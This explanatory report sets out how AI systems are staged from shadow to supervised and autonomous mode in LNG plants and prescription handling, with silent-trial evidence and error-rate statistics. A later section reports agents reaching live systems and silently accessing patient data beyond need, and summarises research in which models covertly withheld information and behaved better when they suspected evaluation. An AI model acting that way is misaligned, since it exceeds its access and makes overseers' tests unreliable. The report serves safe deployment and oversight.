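# Shadow mode before supervised mode: how AI systems are staged into LNG operations and prescription handling

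## What are shadow mode, supervised mode and deployment gates?

Staged deployment gradually introduces an AI system into work where a mistake could injure someone or break the law. The organisation first runs the system in shadow mode, on live data but without using its output. It then moves the system to supervised mode, where a qualified person must approve each action. Later, the system may act with less review if its record justifies it. A deployment gate separates each stage from the next and gives named people the chance to refuse to go on.

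The practice has become more pressing because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. The term "AI agent" now usually means a language model with tools that let it look up records, fill in forms or change settings over many steps. The main cases here are running plants that liquefy natural gas and handling prescriptions. They have little in common except that errors can have serious consequences. An error in a gas plant can cause a fire, and one in a pharmacy can harm a patient and create legal trouble for the clinician whose name is on the order.

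### The two settings

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas, mostly methane, cooled to a liquid at about −162 °C. The liquid takes up roughly one six-hundredth of the gas's volume, which makes it practical to ship across an ocean. A liquefaction plant removes water, carbon dioxide and other impurities that would freeze in the equipment, then cools the gas in heat exchangers, where refrigerants carry the heat away. Large compressors circulate the refrigerants. Import terminals warm the liquid back into gas.

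Spilled LNG boils immediately and spreads as a cold vapour cloud that can burn when it mixes with air. The liquid is cold enough to crack ordinary carbon steel, and some common refrigerants, such as propane, are also flammable. Plants therefore have two layers of automation. Operators adjust the ordinary control system all day. Below it, an independent safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, regardless of what the control system does. An AI system that adjusts a compressor is part of the control layer.

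Prescriptions differ in how much fresh judgement they need. To write a new prescription, a clinician assesses the patient and decides to start a drug. A renewal extends a treatment that the patient already takes, usually because the authorised supply has run out, and the judgement lies mostly in checking whether anything has changed: a new diagnosis, another drug, an overdue blood test. (An American "refill" is less than a renewal. The pharmacy simply dispenses a further supply that the prescriber has already authorised.)

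In this report, a "referral" is a prescription that reaches a US specialty pharmacy with the clinical and insurance records the pharmacy needs to dispense the drug and get paid for it. Elsewhere in medicine, the word usually means sending a patient to another clinician. Specialty pharmacies deal in costly drugs that need special handling or close monitoring. Much of the work in a referral is assembling and checking documents, but a mistake can still delay a cancer drug or let a wrong dose through.

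### Four stages, two questions

Two questions are enough to tell the stages apart: who sees the AI's output, and what must happen before it takes effect?

| Stage | Who sees the output | What must happen before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Only evaluators, who do not act on it | It never takes effect |
| Advisory mode | The person responsible for the decision | That person carries out the action |
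| Supervised mode | A qualified person, who receives a prepared action | That person approves it |
| Autonomous mode | People who monitor the system, often afterwards | Nothing more, if the action lies within fixed limits |

For example, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years asks for another 90-day supply. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, so doctors check it from time to time, and this patient's last test was 14 months ago.

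In shadow mode, the AI processes the request and the record, then logs its recommendation to renew for 90 days. Nobody treating the patient sees this. The doctor, working as usual, notices the old test and orders a new one before she renews. An evaluator later finds the disagreement in the log, and the AI's mistake has not affected the patient. In advisory mode, the recommendation appears next to the request, and the doctor reads it, makes her own decision and writes any renewal herself. In supervised mode, the AI drafts the complete order, which waits in a queue until she signs or rejects it.

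In autonomous mode, the system sends an order straight to the pharmacy if it meets limits the clinic set beforehand, such as an unchanged dose and a potassium test within the past year. This patient has not had a potassium test in that time, so the system escalates the request, which means handing it to a qualified person, in this case the doctor. A pilot programme in Utah aims to reach autonomous mode for routine renewals.

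AI control of a refrigerant compressor goes through the same stages. The compressor needs a minimum flow of gas. Below that it goes into surge, in which gas repeatedly reverses direction through the machine, and the shaking can wreck seals and bearings. An AI might calculate that the compressor could run one per cent slower and still meet the day's production, which would save energy but bring the machine a little closer to surge. In shadow mode, the lower speed is logged while the operators carry on as before. In advisory mode, which process engineers call open loop, it appears on the operator's screen, and the operator either types in the new setting or keeps the old one. In supervised mode, the AI enters the new setting as a pending change and the operator confirms it. In autonomous mode, or closed loop, the AI changes the speed by itself within a permitted band, with the surge protection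 and the safety instrumented system still in place.

Advisory and supervised mode both keep a human in the loop, with the same veto on paper. But a tired or distracted doctor can issue a prescription renewal with one click in supervised mode, whereas in advisory mode there is no renewal unless she writes it. Supervised mode is therefore more vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it.

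Each type of decision has its own stage, so one system can be at several stages at once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes a readiness checklist for organisations, which covers defining which of an agent's decisions need human review before execution, which need it afterwards and which need none. For example, a clinic could let the AI renew prescriptions on its own when the dose is unchanged, but require a signature for every change of dose.

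Some papers define shadow mode more loosely than the table above does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security for agents, defines it as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its side effects, which leaves open who may read the output. Medicine uses a stricter meaning. In *The silent trial*, a paper on testing a model for kidney disease in infants, the clinicians are blind to the model's predictions so that the predictions cannot influence care. The stricter meaning is more useful because a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer can no longer give an independent answer to compare it with. A system whose output goes to working staff is in advisory mode, even if the project plan calls it shadow mode.

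### What a gate consists of

A gate needs criteria, evidence, a sign-off and a route back.

Exit criteria are measurable conditions that the system must meet before a stage may end. The organisation writes them down before the stage begins, because a team that has spent half a year on a system will find reasons to accept whatever results it gets. At the first gate described by Qi and colleagues, an agent replays known incidents and must show no regressions on the highest-priority scenarios. At the second, in simulation, its rate of catastrophic events must stay below a limit, for example 0.1 per cent. A pharmacy could use the same kind of condition but would need a lower limit, because 0.1 per cent would allow close to 100 catastrophes in 100,000 renewals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties release criteria to the system's autonomy, the sensitivity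 of its domain and the range of things it can do. It also calls for criteria for updating and withdrawing a system, which teams in a hurry to launch may leave for later.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) arrange tests as a ladder: stored data, replayed incidents, a sandbox, shadow mode on live incidents, and finally narrow, reversible action in production. They allow no claim that goes higher than the highest rung on which the system has been tested. A good shadow record for the renewal system therefore supports a claim about the quality of its answers, but it is little evidence of what doctors will do once they can see those answers. Testing that has to wait for advisory or supervised mode.

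Some gates also require specific tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires developers to document how the system performs on deliberately difficult images, such as scans with severe distortion from metal implants, before it can leave the shadow stage. For agents, Zhao and colleagues want reviewers to know which tool calls change the state of the live system and what would trigger a rollback.

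Sign-off is recorded approval by a named person who is accountable for it and has the power to refuse. If nobody at a meeting can change the launch date, the meeting can report progress but can't provide sign-off.

Demotion is the return of a system to an earlier stage after an error, a drop in performance or a change to the system. Zhao and colleagues allow for it by making promotion reversible. In their scheme, an agent goes back to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the data it receives changes, and it stays there until the team has rebuilt the evidence. For the compressor, replacing a flow sensor might be enough to trigger demotion, because the AI would then receive different inputs from those on which it was approved, even though its software had not changed.

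Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a route of this kind for robot software and tested it on simulated handling tasks. Each new version of a skill had to pass compatibility checks, a sandbox and a shadow run before activation, and the system could demote it at any point. Installing new versions directly gave somewhat better task success, 72.9 per cent against 67.4, but the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60 per cent by the last of six rounds, compared with zero on the staged route. Rollback was less reliable, succeeding in 79.8 per cent of the cases in which a skill's behaviour drifted after activation. That figure comes from simulated robot arms and should not be applied to a gas plant, but rollback still needs testing as much as activation does. Even when rollback works, restoring last month's software cannot undo physical effects such as a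 damaged compressor or a tablet that the patient has swallowed.

### How a canary release differs

Web companies have another way of introducing changes gradually, which people sometimes describe in the same terms. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. One part of the service, the canary, receives the change, and the rest serves as the control. The canary handles a small share of real cases live, so a faulty version affects the people in that share.

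Staging by authority limits what the system may do, while a canary release limits how many cases it handles. The two can vary independently. A clinic could run shadow mode on every renewal request without risk to patients, or run autonomous mode on two requests in every hundred. Using both is sensible, and Zhao and colleagues ask for repeated evidence from both shadow runs and canaries before an agent may act in a closed loop. Qi and colleagues separate the two in their recommended testing sequence, but their table of release gates puts "shadow mode or limited traffic live deployment" in a single tier. That is a poor grouping for prescriptions or compressors, because the same gate could cover a stage in which the AI's errors have no effect and one in which they can affect a patient or a machine.

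Canary releases also depend on quick feedback and large numbers of similar cases. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, puts the expected length of a canary rollout at minutes or hours, but harm from a drug that should have been stopped may take weeks to appear. An LNG plant's instruments respond within seconds, but the plant has only a few large compressors, too few to give an AI control of two per cent of them. The nearest equivalent would be to confine the AI to one machine, or to hours when extra staff are on site.

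### Where the practice comes from

Several fields developed something like shadow mode, apparently for their own reasons. In business computing, its predecessor was parallel running. A firm replacing its accounts system would run the old and new versions side by side on the same inputs, compare the outputs and retire the old system once it trusted the new one. This was safe but expensive, because staff had to do everything twice. Both systems should have produced the same total, so a mismatch meant there was an error. AI projects often lack this advantage. Two competent doctors can disagree about a prescription renewal, so a mismatch between doctor and AI does not by itself show which was wrong.

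Process engineers have long commissioned advanced controllers in open loop, where the controller calculates its moves but its outputs stay disconnected. The engineers compare those moves with what the operators did, then close the loop, often a few variables at a time. Automated driving follows a similar sequence, which Qi and colleagues describe as closed course, then shadow, then a limited operating domain. In the shadow step, the software works out what it would have done while something else, usually a human, drives the car.

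Medicine calls the shadow stage a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as integrating an AI system into the operational systems where it is meant to work, without affecting patient care. They note that it is also called "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and wide variation in how they were described, so searching for any one of these terms will miss part of the literature. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for selecting heart-rhythm drugs, makes a silent trial the third of six steps, before any study in which clinicians see the output.

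Recent papers on AI agents by Zhao and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues also place a shadow stage before live action. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised people and six could investigate on their own but not change anything. The other two could change a live system within tight restrictions, but neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

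*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent, because it exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems and the corrections that employees make unnoticed. It also lists safety control among the uses that such companies should avoid. An LNG operator has far more engineering staff than these companies, so the advice may not fully apply. But it does imply that some functions, presumably including a plant's safety instrumented system, should never enter the staging sequence, however good a shadow record might look.

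## What can a shadow run show, and what does it miss?

A shadow run can reveal faults that a test on stored data misses, because stored data has already been selected and cleaned. But a careless set-up can make the results unreliable, and even a well-run test leaves some questions unanswered.

### Setting up the run

The team first copies the live inputs, so that the AI receives every renewal request that reaches the clinic and every reading that the compressor's operators see. The copy must contain only what the staff could have known when they made their decision. If the AI's copy of a morning request includes a blood result from that evening, the AI will look better than it would be in use. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, give this as one reason why results on stored data can mislead, since a variable that seems available in the archive may be missing when a live system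 has to make its prediction. STEP is software for running silent trials in pathology, and three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts from an ordinary stained tissue slide whether a tumour carries a mutation in the gene EGFR.

Next, the team removes the system's ability to write or send anything. The AI's account has permission to read the patient record but not to change it. The team replaces any tool that would send an order or change a compressor's speed with one that only records the request. In a gas plant, the readings can travel over a one-way link that physically cannot carry a signal back to the control network.

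The model, its instructions, its tools and its settings then stay frozen until the run ends. If any of them changes partway through, the results from before and after the change describe different systems. STEP attaches the model's name and version to every job, so a repeated search for new cases doesn't run the same version on the same slide twice. Freezing is harder with language models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts and the documents a model draws on change over time. A clinic that rents its model should ask the provider for a fixed version. If it can't get one, it should at least log the version with every answer and restart the count after a change.

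During a shadow run, the AI's output must stay hidden from staff and, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* specifies, out of the medical record, where a clinician could come across it later. An evaluator reading the log may see that the AI has caught a dangerous drug interaction that the doctor missed. Staying silent would protect the experiment but put the patient at risk. The protocol should therefore name, in advance, someone who can warn the doctor. The team should then mark that case, because the doctor's later decisions are no longer independent of the AI.

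The log records every proposed action with its inputs, its time and the version that produced it, as well as every failure to produce one. Campanella and colleagues point out that a live system can fail before the model runs at all, because it overlooks an eligible case or cannot find the image, and that a correct result can arrive too late to be useful. They suggest measuring the share of eligible cases that the system picks up, the share it completes and how long it takes. A renewal system that answers 80 per cent of requests very well and crashes on the rest would look excellent if the team scored only completed cases.

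### When the AI and the human disagree

A shadow run lets the team compare each action the system proposes with what the staff did. The obvious score is concordance, the share of cases in which the two agree. Concordance is simple to calculate, but it is easily misread because it assumes the staff were right.

In the lisinopril example, the doctor noticed the old potassium test and the AI missed it. On a busier day, the AI could have noticed it and the doctor missed it, and the log would have shown the same mismatch. The doctor may also know something that is not in the record, perhaps because the patient phoned that morning. Or both answers may be acceptable, as when one doctor renews for 90 days and another for 30 days with a test in between. An AI that had learned a clinic's habit of overlooking old blood tests would almost always agree with its doctors, even when they were making that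 mistake.

Experts therefore need to judge the disagreements against written criteria, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should check some of the agreements too. Suppose the AI and the doctors agree on 950 of 1,000 renewals, and the experts find that the AI was wrong in 20 of the 50 disagreements. They then check a random 190 of the 950 agreements and find four in which both the doctor and the AI were wrong. That suggests about 20 shared errors among the 950, which a review of the disagreements alone would have missed, and raises the AI's estimated total from 20 to 40. An estimate based on four cases is rough, and rarer errors require larger samples.

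Sometimes the patient's later course can serve as the reference standard, but clinicians influence that as well. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for a model that estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will deteriorate. If the model gives a high risk and nothing happens, it may have raised a false alarm, or a nurse may have seen the same signs and prevented the crisis. The record often doesn't label prevented crises, so the two cases look alike.

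One paper sets out a protocol for a six-month silent trial in a 42-bed paediatric unit at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients while they take part. A trainee scans a code at the patient's bed, which ensures that the assessment happens there, and enters a risk estimate before the software reveals the model's. The trainee can then correct the model's latest estimate and write down why. With about 200 admissions a month, the trial could cover up to 1,200 patients. The paper reports no results from the trial.

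The order of those steps matters most because the trainee's first answer is independent of the model, and the second shows how far the model's estimate changes that answer. A clinic could copy this for prescription renewals by having a pharmacist who is not treating the patient decide on a sample of requests before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### What silent trials have found

The clearest example of a silent trial that prevented a mistake comes from the same hospital. Its researchers had built a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, and the model predicted from an ultrasound image which ones would need surgery.

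The usual measure for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *The silent trial* reports that the model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which covered 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients. The team then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, and it scored 0.50.

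At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. It caught all 136 obstructed kidneys, a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but wrongly flagged the other 387. If sensitivity had been the only exit criterion, the model would have passed despite being useless at that threshold.

The researchers looked for differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney made little difference. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the score rose to 0.85.

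That figure alone would be weak evidence, because the team had found the fix on the same 523 kidneys. The researchers then retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on fresh cases. The model scored 0.91, or 0.92 using the images alone. Sensitivity was above 90 per cent in every subgroup they checked, including those defined by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code. The reference standard was still imperfect, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

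A gas plant could have the same kind of fault. Its archive might store compressor readings as one-minute averages while the live feed delivers a noisier value every second. A model trained on the archive would receive inputs unlike its training data, and a shadow run would reveal this before the model changed any settings. In simulated robot tests by Qin and colleagues, shadow runs revealed 40 per cent of the upgrade regressions that sandbox tests alone missed.

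Few silent trials are as thorough as the second Toronto one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles to find its 75 trials. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site, and those that did varied greatly in how much they checked. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a statement from Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review.

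CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is developing guidance on silent trials. In their paper introducing the project, McCradden and colleagues write that hospitals can use these trials to choose risk thresholds, check data security and test whether the system fits the workflow, as well as to measure accuracy. McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory for hospitals adopting AI. Until there is a standard for these trials, a gate committee told that a team has completed one should ask what the reference standard was and who applied it.

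### Why each site has to run its own

A supplier may offer its own test results or a regulator's authorisation in place of a local shadow run, but authorisation doesn't necessarily mean that a device has been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had undergone such an evaluation.

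The best-documented warning about suppliers' results concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63.

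Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validation scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754, for a combined score of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the pooled results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. A score also may not show how a model performs at the threshold staff would use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the model's standard alerts caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the alerts were correct.

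Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the researchers considered them too imprecise to show when a patient became ill. Two tests of the same model, both done in good faith, can therefore disagree because they define the right answer differently.

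Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It performed better than the old version at every site, but results still varied widely between sites. The table gives the results at the score threshold that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases counted.

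| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's results. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without one. These exclusions, shown in the last column, made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Both the share of cases caught and the share excluded depend on how each hospital works, including how quickly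 its laboratory returns a blood count.

The result also depends on the counting method. The table counts each hospital encounter once. Judging every score instead on whether sepsis followed within four hours lowers Michigan's AUROC to 0.75 and the share of cases caught at the same threshold from 60 to 25 per cent. Under a gate criterion of "AUROC above 0.8", this model would pass or fail depending on the counting method, which the criterion does not specify.

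In the 2026 study, the new version sent alerts to staff while the old one ran silently. This could make the new version look more accurate than it was, because the study counted a patient as having suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient would then be more likely to count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They write that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A hospital that has no such system yet can run both silently.

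### What follows from an action nobody took

A shadow run can measure the workload a system would create. For the new Epic model, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. A shadow run can't show whether they would read the thirtieth alert as carefully as the first. That depends on staffing, screen design and automation bias, whose effects on staff don't appear while the output is hidden. The Toronto protocol gives a first indication by recording how trainees' estimates change, but those trainees have no patient to treat and no queue waiting.

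Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish monitoring a model's technical performance from establishing that its use causes better outcomes for patients, which requires a trial or careful causal analysis. Good discrimination in a shadow run is a measure of technical performance. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests a limited rollout, with close monitoring and stopping rules fixed in advance, for language-model features that directly influence what users do.

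A shadow run also can't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed the AI's proposal. The log contains the proposal, but only the outcome of the doctor's actual decision. If the AI proposes a potassium test and the doctor renews the prescription without one, nobody learns the patient's potassium level. It may be dangerous for months while the patient feels well.

For a single prescription renewal, experts can often judge from the record whether the proposed action was reasonable. In process control, each action changes the next input, so a shadow run differs more with every step from what would happen if the AI's proposals were carried out. Suppose the AI proposes slowing the compressor by one per cent and the operator leaves it alone. Five minutes later, the machine is unchanged and the AI proposes the same thing. After an hour, the log contains 12 proposals of one per cent.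 It doesn't show whether the AI would have stopped after one small reduction or continued until the machine was running 11 per cent slower and close to surge.

Some controllers make this worse because they add up past errors and increase their correction until the error disappears. In shadow mode the correction never reaches the plant, so the error persists and the proposed correction keeps growing. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the controller to the plant's actual settings at each step, but then they test only its first adjustment from each starting point. To see the effect of a whole sequence of adjustments, they need a simulator or a closely supervised trial on the plant.

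Off-policy evaluation, a partial remedy from statistics, uses records of past human decisions to estimate how well a different decision-maker would have done. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials, since randomised trials are expensive. In its simplest form, the method weights each past case by the probability that the AI would have chosen the human's action, divided by the probability that a human would choose it. If the AI would choose an action 80 per cent of the time and doctors choose it 40 per cent of the time, the cases in which a doctor chose it count double.

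The method fails when humans never do what the AI proposes. If no operator has ever run the compressor that slowly, there are no cases to weight. Sequences of actions are even harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If each of twenty steps has a weight of two, the sequence gets a weight of about a million, and the whole estimate then depends on a few unusual days. Training on past records has a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on logged data may behave unpredictably if conditions differ even slightly from those in the log. An AI will create such differences itself if it moves a plant away from its usual settings.

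### Agents that can still reach the live system

A model that scores ultrasound images can do little that shadow mode needs to block. An agent usually has an account and a set of tools, each with its own password or key. If those credentials still work on the live system, the agent is not in shadow mode, and one forgotten permission can let it send a real prescription while everyone believes it is only being tested.

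In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured tests had let their agents reach the systems of real organisations. Clinics and plant operators usually have less experience than those laboratories in containing agents, so they should expect to make similar mistakes and check for them. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs, limiting what each credential can access and running actions in a sandbox. The team should also test that these limits work. Before the run, an engineer can try to write a note in a dummy patient's record from the agent's account and confirm that the record system refuses. During the run, the team can compare the record system's access log with the agent's log. Any action that appears only in the access log is a reason to stop the run.

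An agent can also do harm by reading data it doesn't need. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested five language models on nine clinical tasks, some of which did not require protected health information. The researchers planted a traceable marker in the patient data and counted a trial as silent access if the agent retrieved the data but the marker did not appear in its answer. Written instructions and a policy of using only the minimum necessary data reduced unnecessary access but did not eliminate it. The test requests included deliberate attempts to provoke such access, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary renewals. Still, a reviewer who read only the final answers would have missed every case of silent access. A shadow log for an agent therefore has to record each tool call as well as the final recommendation, and the record system should block data the agent doesn't need instead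 of relying on instructions.

An agent that works in many steps has the same problem in shadow mode as the compressor controller, because after its first blocked action, real events no longer follow from its decisions. Suppose an agent at a specialty pharmacy notices that a referral lacks a laboratory result and tries to message the clinic. Shadow mode blocks the message, so the clinic never replies. The team can end the run there and score only the steps so far. It can invent a reply, but everything the agent does afterwards then depends on that invention. If a pharmacist happened to send the clinic a similar message, the team can pass on the real reply. This provides the best evidence available, but only for cases in which the pharmacist and the agent decided to do the same thing.

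An invented reply may also reveal that the work is a test, and some models behave differently when they notice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions such as deliberately withholding relevant information fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions are real. OpenAI has released several newer models since o3, so these rates should not be applied to current systems.

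A shadow run is harder for the agent to recognise as a test than an artificial evaluation is, because its cases are real. Clues are more likely to come from the equipment around the agent, such as an account named "shadow-test" or an order tool that always reports success within a millisecond. The team can remove these clues by giving the shadow tools the same names, delays and error messages as the live ones. It should then compare the agent's behaviour in shadow and supervised mode. If the same version escalated 12 per cent of requests in shadow mode but escalates only 7 per cent of similar requests once its drafts reach a doctor, the shadow record no longer describes the system in use, and the team should find out why before relying on that record again.

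## How much evidence is enough to open a gate?

Suppose experts find no serious error in any of the 250 cases from a renewal system's shadow run. The gate committee can't conclude that the error rate is zero, because a system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases would get through 250 without one about 78 per cent of the time. But the committee can calculate how high the error rate could be before a clean record became implausible.

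### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability of a serious error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the probability that n of them contain no serious error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result counts as implausible if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the limit lies where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies each limit to a clinic that handles 20,000 renewals a year.

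| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 2 |

The renewal pilot in Utah has phases of 250 and 1,000 patients, which together make the 1,250 in the second row.

These limits are the highest rates compatible with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. A system with a true rate of one in 10,000 would show no error in 250 cases about 97.5 per cent of the time, and a system with a rate of one in a million would almost always do so. 250 cases are too few to distinguish these two systems, but an error-free record of that length makes a rate of 2 or 3 per cent very unlikely. If the experts find one serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.9 per cent for 250 cases.

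Engineers who assess safety software use the same arithmetic. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, says that showing a failure probability below 10^−x takes 3 × 10^x failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6 × 10^x for 99 per cent. He also insists on two conditions that people often forget: future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and the assessors must have detected every failure. In one of his examples, a developer assured the assessors that some software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer. A long clean record from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the dependence.

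The calculation can easily account for errors the experts miss. If they would recognise only 80 per cent of serious errors, 250 apparently clean cases put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.5 per cent instead of 1.2.

Independence is harder to judge. Twelve monthly renewals for one patient on an unchanged drug are closer to one case than to twelve. Language models may also answer the same request differently on different runs, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* warns that a single run may not characterise an agent's behaviour. Running a difficult request 20 times is a good way to find an occasional error, but it covers only one patient's situation, so the team shouldn't count it as 20 cases in the formula.

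### When the event is too rare to count

A busy clinic can collect 250 renewals in a few days. A gas plant might go through only a few start-ups a year, and the compressors pass through unusual conditions each time. After four clean start-ups, the formula gives an upper limit of about 53 per cent on the AI's failure rate, so the AI could still be one that fails half the time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a less extreme answer. If a software development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone with no other knowledge. Applied to four successful start-ups, the formula gives a one-in-six chance that the next one goes wrong.

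For comparison, engineers grade safety functions that act on demand by safety integrity level. The lowest level requires an average failure probability below 10 per cent, according to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). Showing that by counting alone would take 29 start-ups without a failure, or more than 14 years at two a year. An AI in the control layer doesn't need such a rating, but four successes are far too few to show that it meets even the lowest level.

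Simulation and replay therefore have to supply part of the evidence. A simulator can run 30,000 start-ups with different weather, feed gas and equipment faults while the real plant runs one. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives a limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce. If it models every valve as moving smoothly, the only evidence about sticking valves still comes from the four real start-ups.

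Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to include such doubts, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If the engineers are 95 per cent confident that the simulator is adequate, they can't claim a failure probability below 5 per cent, whether they simulate 30,000 start-ups or 30 million. Littlewood and Strigini later observed, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that confidence was now limited by the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct.

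Replaying past data requires its own assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. As with the prevented crises in intensive care, a safe outcome doesn't show whether the intervention was needed. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the model they use. Successive decisions are also related, so they are at best approximately independent. A year of minute-by-minute compressor readings contains about 525,000 rows but may include only a few dozen distinct operating situations.

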